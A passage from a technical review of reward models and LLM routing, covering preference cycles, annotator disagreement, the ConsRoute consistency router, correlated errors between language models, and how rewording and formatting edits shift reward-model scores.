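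These scores put the responses in the right order but give the wrong probabilities. The Bradley–Terry formula gives X a 73% chance of beating Y, when the true figure is 88%, and an 88% chance of beating Z, when it is 73%. Cyclic structure can therefore distort soft labels even when the preferences don't form a cycle. A pure cycle, such as the one from the three annotators, has only a cyclic part, which scores can't represent. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model predicts a tie for each pair even though a majority of annotators prefers one of the two responses.

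### The General Preference Model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replaced the score with a vector. In the simplest version of their General Preference Model (GPM), each response is a vector of length 1 and is fully described by its angle on a circle. The model calculates

preference for i over j = sin(angle of i − angle of j)

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign. If X is at 240°, Y at 120° and Z at 0°, the three vectors are 120° apart and

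- X over Y = sin(240° − 120°) = 0.87
- Y over Z = sin(120° − 0°) = 0.87
- Z over X = sin(0° − 240°) = 0.87

All three preferences in the cycle are positive and equally strong. The logistic function turns 0.87 into a probability of 70%. Zhang and colleagues divide the value by a constant before applying the function. In their experiments they set the constant to 0.1, which raises the probability to 99.98%.

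The full model places each response on several circles and adds up the results from each circle, using weights that depend on the prompt. With enough circles, it can represent any table of pairwise preferences. It also takes little compute to run, because the network processes each response only once. Comparing 16 responses takes 16 passes, while a model that processes two responses together needs 120, one for each pair.

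To test the GPM on cycles, Zhang and colleagues used a dataset with separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They picked responses whose preferences formed a cycle when the criterion changed from one comparison to the next, for example from honesty to helpfulness. The GPM predicted all of these preferences correctly, while Bradley–Terry reward models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%, below the limit of two in three.

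This shows that the GPM can represent cycles, but it isn't evidence that cycles are common. The researchers built the cycles themselves and tested the models on held-out pairs from the same dataset they used for training. The models' input also didn't include the criterion being applied. A reward model that received the criterion along with the response could have scored honesty and helpfulness separately, with no cycle in either set of scores.

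The GPM also did better on RewardBench, which contains ordinary preference pairs. Average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter network, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter network. But each RewardBench comparison has only one better and one worse response, and two responses can't form a cycle. Single scores could in principle get every pair right, so the improvement must have another cause, such as the GPM being easier to train.

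Zhang and colleagues used the GPM to train language models, with mixed results. In all 12 comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, models trained with the GPM had a higher win rate than models trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model. But they also wrote longer answers, and after a correction for length they had a lower win rate in 10 of the 12.

### Later versions of the model

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that a GPM with only one circle can't represent a cycle of three responses together with a fourth response, W, that beats all three. W can beat all three only if they lie within one half of the circle, but the members of a cycle have to be spread around the whole of it. With more circles, the GPM can represent W in some cases, but for any fixed number of circles there are cycles for which it can't.

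Their solution is to add an ordinary score:

preference for i over j = score of i − score of j + cyclic part

If W scores 2, the other three score 0, and the cyclic part never exceeds 1, then W wins every comparison by at least 1. The other three can still form a cycle.

On RewardBench 2, this hybrid scored 57.6% with a 2-billion-parameter network, compared with 56.4% for the best GPM and 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. With 8 billion parameters, the hybrid scored 71.0%, while the best GPM and Bradley–Terry both scored 70.1%, so the GPM no longer had an advantage over single scores.

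Huang and colleagues emphasize the part of the benchmark that tests ties, where the larger hybrid scored 74.51% and Bradley–Terry 73.53%. The difference is one question, with 76 correct answers out of 102 for the hybrid and 75 for Bradley–Terry. It is also unclear how much of the hybrid's overall gain comes from cycles. The theory behind the split requires the vectors to average zero, but Huang and colleagues found that they didn't, so the cyclic part had probably learned some of the ordinary ranking too.

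Umer and colleagues report a much larger benefit from using the GPM in reinforcement learning. Their method samples eight responses to each prompt and compares them on each circle separately. It then rescales the results to give every circle the same spread, and adds them up. This makes it harder for the language model to get a high reward by improving in one respect, such as length, while getting worse in others. A monitor also reduces the weight of any circle that starts to dominate.

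The language model trained this way had a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.9% for reinforcement learning with a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size. With one circle instead of three, the win rate was 44.2%. Most of the gain thus came from keeping several aspects of quality separate during training, which doesn't require cyclic preferences. Umer and colleagues used one language model and one preference dataset, and they warn that the best number of circles may differ for other data.

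### How common cycles are

Singh and Davidov note that researchers disagree about how often real preferences are cyclic. In *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2017), Duan, Li and colleagues looked for three-way cycles in seven datasets and found them in six. The rates ranged from 0.19% for films and 1.77% for jokes to 23.9% for characters in a fighting game and 97.6% for players of the online game Dota.

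Two sets of sushi preferences suggest that some apparent cycles are noise. One set had 100,000 comparisons of 10 kinds of sushi, about 2,200 per pair, and contained no cycles. The other had 25,000 comparisons of 100 kinds, about five per pair, and Duan and colleagues reported a cycle rate of 26.9%. If 65% of people prefer one kind of sushi to another, a majority of five randomly chosen people will favour the less popular kind 24% of the time. With that many wrong majorities, cycles will appear even if the true preferences have a consistent order.

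Allowing for cycles also did little to improve predictions. On the five datasets where Duan and colleagues could test it, their model was between 0.02 and 0.26 percentage points more accurate than Bradley–Terry, less than the variation between test runs. They argue that average accuracy understates the problem, because a few wrong predictions can have serious consequences.

A router that chooses between two models doesn't need to handle cycles among responses to a prompt, since a cycle needs at least three responses. With a larger pool, representing a cycle still doesn't determine which model the router should choose. In the example with three vectors, X beats Y by 0.87 and loses to Z by 0.87, so its average margin is 0. Y and Z also average 0, so the router would face a three-way tie, just as it would with equal scores.

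### One score for people who disagree

Disagreement between annotators is a more common problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a preference but isn't part of the reward model's input. Hidden context can be the annotator's identity, the day of the week, or the criterion the annotator applied.

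Suppose half the annotators want detail and half want brevity, and they compare a long, a medium and a short response. The first group ranks them long, medium, short, and the second group ranks them in reverse. In the pooled data, each response wins half of its comparisons, so the reward model gives all three the same score. The scores would also be equal if no annotator cared about length.

When groups with different preferences are unequal in size, the reward model's ranking of responses depends on which other responses are in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training on pooled preferences ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer a response to each of the others. The proof assumes that every pair is equally common in the training data.

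Take two responses, P and Q, and suppose 60% of annotators prefer P. Developers then add a third response, Q2, which is a slightly worse version of Q. Everyone prefers Q to Q2, but the 40% who like Q better than P also like Q2 better than P:

| Response | Preferred to P | Preferred to Q | Preferred to Q2 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Q | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
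| Q2 | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Q now gets a higher score than P. The Bradley–Terry model fitted to these figures predicts that 58% of people prefer Q to P, although 60% prefer P. If a large model wrote P and a small model wrote Q, a third response that neither wrote would have reversed the label.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also exploit the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like P falsely claimed to prefer Q2 to Q, Q's count would drop to 40% and P would come first again. Other voting rules have drawbacks too. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, explains that, according to social choice theory, there is no perfect way to combine people's preferences.

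### Votes don't reveal how much people care

Pooled preferences can also favour a response with a lower average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. For the few who qualify, the information could determine whether they can afford college.

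Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and value an answer without the grant at 1 and an answer with it at 0. The other 20% value the answer without it at 0 and the answer with it at 10. The average value is 2.0 with the grant and 0.8 without it. But 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 higher.

More data would not correct the score. If low-income users valued the grant information at 1 instead of 10, its average value would be 0.2 and leaving it out would be the better choice, but every user would vote as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, however many it has. This weakens the case for one score, which requires scores that equal true value, because Bradley–Terry training generally can't guarantee even the right order.

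It does give the right order in some situations, for example when annotators' opinions vary around each response's average value independently and in the same way for every response, such as following the same bell curve. Ordinary inconsistency between annotators may come close to meeting this condition. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet it, because opinions vary far more about the answer that mentions the grant.

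Giving less weight to strong feelings can also be good. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system that maximised average value could end up serving a small group with extreme preferences.

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) show that when each user provides only a limited amount of data, comparisons between two responses aren't enough to identify users' different preferences, even with infinitely many users, but rankings of three or more responses are.

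The example with three lengths helps explain why. If half the annotators ranked the responses medium, long, short and the other half ranked them in reverse, each response would again win half its comparisons. The comparison results would be the same as before, but full rankings would show that annotators now ranked the medium response first or last instead of in the middle.

### Scoring with a range of values

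Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden context on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, and the combined data did not indicate which criterion applied to which pair. They measured how often each model gave a harmful response a higher score than a safe one, using prompts designed to trick chatbots into misbehaving.

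They also trained reward models that output a range of possible values for each response instead of one score. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability of preferring response a to response b is

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ of a − μ of b) / √(σ² of a + σ² of b))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Another version divides the range into fixed steps and gives each step a probability. Engineers can then rank responses by a cautious estimate, such as the value that a response has only a 1% chance of falling below.

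For example, a harmful but helpful answer might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a refusal a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the refusal has the higher cautious estimate, at about 0 compared with −2.5.

| Preferences used in training | Output used for ranking | Harmful response ranked higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
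| Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean of the range (fixed steps) | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Cautious estimate (fixed steps) | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model's single score was less accurate on helpfulness than a score trained for helpfulness, and it favoured harmful responses far more often than the harmlessness score did. The cautious estimate cut that rate by almost half but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. The mean of the same range did worse than the single score, so the improvement came from using the width of the range.

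The ranges also helped detect hidden context. In the bell-curve version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in value when the training data covered only helpfulness and 77% when it covered only harmlessness, but only 53% when it covered both. Developers could use such a drop as a warning that their annotators were applying different standards.

A range still describes each response separately, so it can't show whether the same people like two responses. In the example with equal groups, two long responses and a short one could all have the same range, with half the annotators rating each response high and half rating it low. Someone who disliked one long response would probably dislike the other and like the short one, but an engineer couldn't predict this from the ranges.

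## Different answers with similar scores

In the ConsRoute study, Qiao and colleagues make the most direct case that answers with similar scores can differ in ways that matter to a router. They argue that a router should predict whether the small model's answer would be consistent with the larger model's, rather than which would score higher.

### How ConsRoute labels a prompt

ConsRoute runs a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on the user's device, one with 14 billion on a nearby "edge" server, and one with 32 billion in the cloud. Qiao and colleagues collected these models' answers to about 36,500 prompts from RouterBench. They then used a reranker, a model built for search that reads a query and a document together and scores how well they match. They gave it the device model's answer and a stronger model's answer instead.

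The label combines this similarity score with a second score:

label = α × similarity + (1 − α) × second score

Qiao and colleagues weighted the two scores equally (α = 0.5). For prompts with a known answer, the second score is 0 if the small model is wrong and the stronger one is right, and 1 otherwise. For other prompts, the language model DeepSeek V3 estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the two answers mean the same thing. Each prompt gets one label from the comparison with the cloud model and another from the comparison with the edge model. The training target is a weighted average of these two labels.

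The router reuses computation that the device model has to do anyway. ConsRoute adds a fixed sentence about the consistency of small and large models' responses to the end of the prompt, then takes the device model's last hidden state. A network with 5 million parameters predicts a consistency score from that state. The device model answers if the score is above an upper threshold, the cloud model answers if it is below a lower threshold, and the edge model answers if it is in between. ConsRoute groups similar prompts, and an optimiser tunes each group's thresholds for accuracy, latency (the time a user waits) and cost.

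### Testing the signals

Qiao and colleagues illustrate their complaint with two answers that differ in content and in how well they follow the prompt's instructions. The reward model gave both similarly high scores, while the reranker detected the mismatch. But following instructions is part of quality, so an accurate reward model would have scored the answers differently. This error is a different problem from that of the curry and omelette recipes, which are equally good and should get equal scores.

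The study then compares three signals with human judgements of whether pairs of answers were consistent:

- the score gap from Qwen2.5-PRM-7B, a process reward model
- the gap in BARTScore, the older quality measure used in *Hybrid LLM*
- the reranker's similarity score

The reranker's scores had the strongest linear relationship with the human labels. Qiao and colleagues show this in three plots, but they don't give the correlations or the number of human labels, so it is hard to judge how large or reliable the difference is.

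The choice of reward model also weakens the comparison. Qwen2.5-PRM-7B was built to score the steps of mathematical solutions, while RouterBench also covers general knowledge, coding and conversation. Outside mathematics, the reward model's scores may be a poor measure of quality. Even in mathematics, process reward models tend to overrate solutions from weaker language models, which would hide some of the small model's mistakes. A general reward model trained on human preferences might have done much better.

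The human labels also favour the reranker, because they measure consistency, which is what the reranker was chosen to measure. Suppose annotators read 100 pairs of equally good poems on different themes and mark every pair as inconsistent. A perfect reward model would give both poems in each pair the same score, so it would appear to have missed 100 inconsistencies. Finding out which signal is better for routing would require annotators to judge whether the small model's answer was good enough to use.

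A second experiment avoids this problem because it depends on accuracy and not on human consistency labels. Qiao and colleagues trained the same router on each of the three signals, with the same prompts, and measured the latency and cost needed to reach a given share of the cloud model's accuracy. The router trained on the reranker's scores consistently needed less of both. This is the study's best evidence for using the reranker, but it shows only that the reranker's labels beat score gaps from a mathematics reward model, not that consistency beats score gaps in general.

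### The headline results

Qiao and colleagues tested the full system on general knowledge (MMLU), school maths (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and conversation (MT-Bench). They report that it achieved at least 95% of the cloud model's performance with 60–65% of its latency and about 70% of its cost. Competing routers, including RouteLLM, typically needed 70–85% of the cloud model's latency for similar accuracy. The abstract gives a saving of nearly 40% on both latency and cost, but the detailed results support only about 30% on cost.

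These percentages may also need converting, because the study's plots use a scale on which 0 means always using the device model and 100 means always using the cloud model. If the headline figures come from that scale, a latency of 60 is 60% of the way from the device model's latency to the cloud model's. If the device model took 1 second and the cloud model took 5, that would be 3.4 seconds, or 68% of the cloud model's latency. A performance of 95 would be more impressive than it looks, because it would mean closing 95% of the performance gap between the two models.

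Other parts of the design also contributed to these results. On GSM8K, adding the fixed sentence about consistency raised accuracy from 82.3% to 87.9%. On HumanEval, performance improved when Qiao and colleagues added the second score to the labels, and again when they tuned the thresholds for each group of prompts. We therefore can't tell from the comparison with other routers how much of the saving came from measuring consistency.

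### Consistency or quality?

The two kinds of label are easiest to compare if the reward scores are accurate. Suppose an engineer uses the small model when the scores are tied, and a consistency label marks a prompt "large" whenever the two answers differ in meaning:

| | Equal quality | Unequal quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | Score gap: small model. Consistency: small model. | Score gap: whichever model wrote the better answer. Consistency: small model. |
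| **Different meaning** | Score gap: small model. Consistency: large model. | Score gap: whichever model wrote the better answer. Consistency: large model. |

When a small and a large model write equally good essays that defend different positions, the score-gap label selects the small model, which saves money. The consistency label selects the large model, which costs more but writes no better. If both models explain the same idea but the large model does so more clearly, the consistency label does not reflect the improvement.

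When the answers differ in both meaning and quality, the two labels agree if the large model's answer is better. If the small model is right and the large one is wrong, following the consistency label gives the wrong answer. If both models give the same wrong answer, the answers match in meaning and quality, so using the cheaper model is sensible under both labels, but neither label indicates that the answer is false.

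The consistency label does better when the reward model scores a fluent but wrong answer from the small model as highly as the large model's correct answer. ConsRoute was designed for this case.

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, provide figures that show how common these cases can be. They gave 250 GSM8K problems to two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 12 billion parameters. The small model was right on 37.2% of them, the large model on 48.4%, and at least one of the two on 57.2%. Those three figures determine the share of problems in each row below. The last column applies ConsRoute's rule for prompts with known answers:

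| Which model is right | Share of problems | Accurate score gap | Consistency label | ConsRoute's second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 28.4% | small | small | 1 (small) |
| Only the large model | 20.0% | large | large | 0 (large) |
| Only the small model | 8.8% | small | large | 1 (small) |
| Neither | 42.8% | small | small if the wrong answers match, otherwise large | 1 (small) |

A router that followed the consistency labels perfectly would be right on 48.4% of the problems, as often as the large model. It keeps the small model's answer only when the large model would have given the same one, so it can never be more accurate than the large model. A router that followed accurate score gaps would be right on 57.2% of the problems and would need the large model for only 20% of them. With the consistency labels, the router would need the large model for between 29% and 72%, depending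 on how often the two models' wrong answers match.

ConsRoute's second score leads to the same choice as an accurate score gap in every row. It treats two different wrong answers as consistent, which makes little sense as a measure of meaning but avoids paying for a second wrong answer. RouterBench mostly marks answers as right or wrong, so this rule probably applied to most of the training prompts. For those prompts, half of the label measures consistency and half compares quality using gold labels.

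The effect on the final label is large. If two answers have a similarity of 0.1, the label is 0.05 when only the large model is right, but 0.55 when only the small model is right or both are wrong. Adding the second score improved results on HumanEval, which suggests that consistency alone was not the best target.

The thresholds add more information about quality. Qiao and colleagues recognise that a small model can handle some simple open-ended prompts even when its answers differ from the large model's. Suppose a group of essay prompts has an average consistency of 0.3. With an upper threshold of 0.6, few would stay on the device. If a threshold of 0.2 saves money without lowering accuracy, the optimiser will select it for that group. A lower threshold helps when a whole group of prompts allows many good answers, but it can't separate a harmless difference from a harmful one within the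 group if both have the same predicted consistency.

A consistency score can also be wrong. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) warns that similarity measures based on embeddings can give "New York City" and "Los Angeles" a high score because the two are closely related, even though they conflict as answers to a question about the largest US city. The opposite error also occurs. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Australia several times, nearly all the answers named Canberra, but some added invented details. An automatic check of whether each answer implied the others found almost complete disagreement. The researchers solved this by comparing only the final answers, which works for a question about a capital city but not for an essay.

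### Can a router find the small model's successes?

The advantage of score gaps on GSM8K comes partly from the 8.8% of problems that only the small model solved. A router would have to identify these from the prompt alone, which may be very difficult. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested four routers on a pool of 15 models. The best single model was right on 92.3% of the questions, and at least one model was right on 96.7%. The best router captured about 9% of the possible improvement, but the margin of error included zero. A language model that read each question and a description of the models' strengths chose the best single model every time.

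If routers can rarely predict when a weaker model will beat a stronger one, a consistency label loses little by ignoring those cases. But Chen's pool included several of the strongest models of mid-2026, which left little room for improvement. The result may not apply to pairs of much smaller models.

Pishehvar and colleagues beat their large model's accuracy by sampling ten answers per problem from the small model and calling the large model when those answers disagreed. At the best setting, accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone. Assuming that compute is proportional to parameters, the extra sampling made this method use about 39% more compute than always using the large model. With five samples, some settings matched or beat the large model's accuracy with slightly less compute.

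In the same experiment, disagreement among the small model's answers was better at identifying its mistakes than at identifying the problems the large model would correct, so engineers need to define the routing target carefully. The small model was wrong on 62.8% of the problems, but the large model would have corrected only 20.0%. A problem the small model got wrong had more disagreement than one it got right about 87% of the time. The equivalent figure for problems the large model would correct was only 73%.

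### When models make the same mistake

Shared errors do little harm to a router that only has to choose between two models. They matter more when engineers treat agreement as evidence that an answer is correct, for example when deciding which answers don't need checking.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models choose the same wrong option in multiple-choice tests, using published answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

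Models from the same company matched more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Some of the matching probably comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead more than one model.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others, much as a consistency label judges the small model's answer against the large model's. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because errors they shared with it counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong where the key was wrong.

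Later studies found similar patterns in harder and more specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Adding more models to a vote doesn't help much if most of them make the same mistake. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

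*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15, 10 of 14 and 6 of 12 cases, depending on the Claude model. Given how often each model picked each letter, chance would have produced matches in 27–38% of cases. The samples are small, and Ding notes that some of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

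The pattern also appears in forecasting, not just in multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could foresee makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

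On MATH-500, a set of maths problems with open-ended answers, Chen found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of the problems. A router choosing among these models therefore could not exceed 94.8% accuracy, whatever labels it learned from. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. The models may also have given different wrong answers to these problems, in which case comparing the answers would at least have revealed a disagreement.

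A formula used by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, helps explain why choosing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the small model accepts 20% of false claims and the large model 10%. The share of false claims that both accept would be 2% if their errors were independent, 6.3% if the errors had a correlation of 0.36, and 5.1% if the correlation were 0.26.

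Gorbett and colleagues found those two correlations, one for pairs of models from the same family and one for pairs from different families, when they used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activations. Mixing families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, mixing families raised the share slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so the models' accuracy matters at least as much as their family.

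When Gorbett and colleagues compared the models' written verdicts instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, which shows that agreement can be weak evidence of truth. The researchers paired each false claim with a true opposite, so half of the claims were false, probably a higher share than in ordinary use. The models also judged claims written in advance. For both reasons, the figure doesn't estimate how often two chatbots' matching answers are wrong.

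Shared errors can also affect ConsRoute's labels, because it compares the device model's answer with both the edge model's and the cloud model's. Suppose the device and edge models give the same wrong answer while the cloud model is right. The device model's answer might score 0.05 against the cloud model's and 0.95 against the edge model's. With equal weights, the final label is 0.50. If the edge model had been right too, the label would have been 0.05, a much clearer signal not to use the device model.

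For a prompt without a known answer, the same final label of 0.50 could also mean that the device model agreed with the cloud model and disagreed with the edge model. The device model would then be the natural choice, whereas in the first case the prompt should go to the cloud. Averaging the two comparisons hides the difference between these cases, much as subtracting two scores does.

### Evidence from other systems

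Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, offer indirect support for ConsRoute. In their system, several small models answer each prompt, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answers only if the small models disagree. They compared this with a common alternative that uses the probabilities a model gives to its own words as a measure of confidence. With a computing budget of 40% of the large model's, agreement gave better results on reading comprehension, summarisation and translation:

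| Task and measure | Agreement | Word probabilities | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (accuracy) | 84.3% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| Summarisation (overlap with a reference) | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| Translation (learned quality score) | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| Trivia from memory (accuracy) | 75.0% | 77.6% | 80.7% |

The advantage was clear only for reading comprehension, and agreement did worse on trivia. Shared gaps in knowledge may be part of the reason, since a passage gives every model the facts it needs, while trivia questions depend on what each model has learned. The results show that agreement is a useful sign of quality, but not whether it is a better one than a reward-model score, because Soiffer and colleagues compared it with word probabilities.

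Hasanaliyev and colleagues' routers chose well without comparing the answers' meanings, which suggests that such a comparison isn't necessary. But the same reward models graded most of those tests, so the results might not show factual errors that the reward models missed.

*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) also relies on quality instead of consistency. A small model drafts each step of a solution, and a reward score determines how readily the system keeps the draft instead of using the large model. The system can therefore keep a good step even if the large model would have written something different. The method's analysis assumes that the large model's steps score at least as well on average as the small model's, which is also the main reason to treat a large model's answer as the standard in ConsRoute.

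*ParetoBandit* (2026) gives a reason not to worry about small gaps between scores. It used an LLM judge to score several models' answers from 0 to 1 and compared the resulting rankings with those of two other judges. On the 30% of prompts where the first judge's scores differed by less than 0.05, agreement among the three judges' rankings was only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the gap was at least 0.20, agreement was 0.57 to 0.71. But choosing the lower-scoring model on a prompt with a small gap lowers the score by at most 0.05, which is less than the typical noise in the judge's score for one response.

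That limit applies only to quality the judge can detect. If the judge scores a false answer 0.82 and a correct one 0.85, choosing the false answer lowers the score by 0.03, however much the mistake harms the user.

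## The same answer with different scores

Qiao and colleagues designed ConsRoute for cases in which different answers get similar scores. Reward models also make the opposite error, giving different scores to the same answer when it is worded differently. Bradley–Terry training doesn't rule this out, because the loss only compares chosen responses with rejected ones. Unless the training data happen to include two versions of the same answer, nothing pushes their scores together. Sampling noise is a separate problem, in which a label changes because the language model wrote a different answer.

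### Rewording the test questions

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the response pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. One prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The preferred response is "Dolphin and shark", and the other response names three animals. In the paraphrased version, the prompt asks for two species that inhabit the sea, and the preferred response becomes "Shark and dolphin".

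Most edits apply to both responses in a pair. Quotation marks around a response might reasonably lower its score, but if both responses have them, their order should stay the same. Wu and colleagues therefore measured how often a reward model still ranked the preferred response first after the edits. They tested seven leading reward models that output a score and three that read both responses and generate a choice.

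They also trained their own reward model in the standard way. The edits lowered its accuracy from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat, and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning, which covers maths and code. Guessing would give 50%. These averages include both mild and adversarial edits, though. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by about 5 to 12 points, depending on the subject.

The leading reward models lost more, between 8 and 16 points, when a language model paraphrased the text. The table gives the accuracy of two Skywork reward models before and after some of the edits:

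| Edit | 8 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the text | 91% → 92% | 79% → 77% |
| One word missing from the prompt and from each response | 91% → 89% | 83% → 79% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys in 30% of words | 91% → 87% | 83% → 66% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 83% → 63% |
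| Answer formats swapped between the two responses (maths) | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% |
| Comment "bad" on each line of the better program and "good" on each line of the worse one | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% |

The last edit is an attack that few engineers will see in ordinary chatbot answers. Paraphrasing matters most for labels, because two language models routinely make the same point in different words. It hurt the smaller model four times as much as typos did, although most people would find a paraphrase easier to read than text with typos.

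Some of the fall in accuracy may not be the reward model's error. Llama-3-70B wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. A paraphrase can fix a clumsy sentence in the worse response or obscure a detail that made the other response better, and an accurate reward model should then change its scores. But the fall in accuracy understates how many labels changed. A drop of 16 points means that at least 16 pairs in 100 changed order. If 4 pairs went from wrong to right, 20 must have gone from right to wrong, for a total of 24 changed labels.

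The format swap exposed a flaw in RewardBench's maths pairs. The correct solution always puts the final answer in a box, using the typesetting language LaTeX, and the incorrect one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues exchanged the two formats, the scores of correct solutions fell and those of incorrect solutions rose. If a large model usually boxes its answers and a small model usually uses a heading, a reward model with this bias would give the large model higher scores on many prompts, even where both language models gave the same answer.

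### Synonyms, length and layout

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of edit. Five add noise to the prompt, such as typos or an irrelevant web link, and five change the responses. The researchers measured how much each edit lowered the Bradley–Terry probability of the preferred response, rather than counting reversals. The effect size is the average fall divided by its standard deviation across pairs, so an average fall of 7 percentage points with a standard deviation of 20 points gives an effect size of 0.35.

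On the chat questions, these edits caused a statistically significant loss of confidence in the following numbers of reward models:

| Edit | Reward models affected, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Translating the responses into another language | 22 |
| Replacing key words in the responses with synonyms | 20 |
| Typos in the prompt | 11 |
| Adding Markdown structure, such as headings and lists, to the responses | 9 |
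| Making the responses longer and more detailed | 4 |

Many reward models are trained mostly on English, which might explain why they judge translated answers less well, but changes in score when words are replaced with synonyms are harder to explain. Zang and colleagues suggest that the reward models may depend more on particular words than on meaning.

The small numbers for length and Markdown are misleading for comparisons between two language models. The test alters both responses in a pair, so a bonus for length largely cancels out. In a routing dataset, one model often writes longer answers than the other, so the bonus can affect the comparison. Wu and colleagues note that longer responses win more often in preference data, which lets a reward model learn length as a shortcut for quality. Earlier research found a strong correlation between length and score.

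Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 for every extra 100 words, and the large model's answers are typically 200 words longer than the small model's. The large model then typically scores 0.6 higher because of length alone. In the earlier example, where it scored 2.6 and the small model scored 2.1, length would account for the whole gap.

Reward models can also favor answers from their own model family. Malik and colleagues used reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tülu to rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. The reward models built on each base ranked answers from that base model, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than the other reward models did. An engineer whose small model shares a base with the reward model may therefore get a few too many "small" labels.

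Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model showed no significant loss of confidence under any of Zang and colleagues' ten edits, although paraphrasing had lowered its accuracy by 15 points in reWordBench. The two tests used different pairs, but the choice of measure may also matter. If rewording shrinks the gap between two answers' scores from 9 to 6, the Bradley–Terry probability falls only from 99.99% to 99.75%. A reward model with very large gaps can therefore look steady on this measure even when its scores change a lot. Some of the Skywork model's effect sizes reached 0.19, larger than a few that counted as significant for other models.

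The two studies also seem to disagree about maths and code. Zang and colleagues found reward models steadier on these than on chat and safety, but Wu and colleagues' own model had its largest drop on reasoning. The hostile comments and swapped formats in reWordBench probably explain much of the difference.

Zang and colleagues also checked whether this fragility affects training. They used each of five fragile and five robust reward models to train a language model twice, once on clean data and once on data with the edits. GPT-5 then compared the two versions, with instructions to ignore style. The version trained on edited data tended to do worse when the reward model was more fragile. The rank correlation was strong, at −0.88, but it comes from only ten reward models.

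### Solutions without their questions

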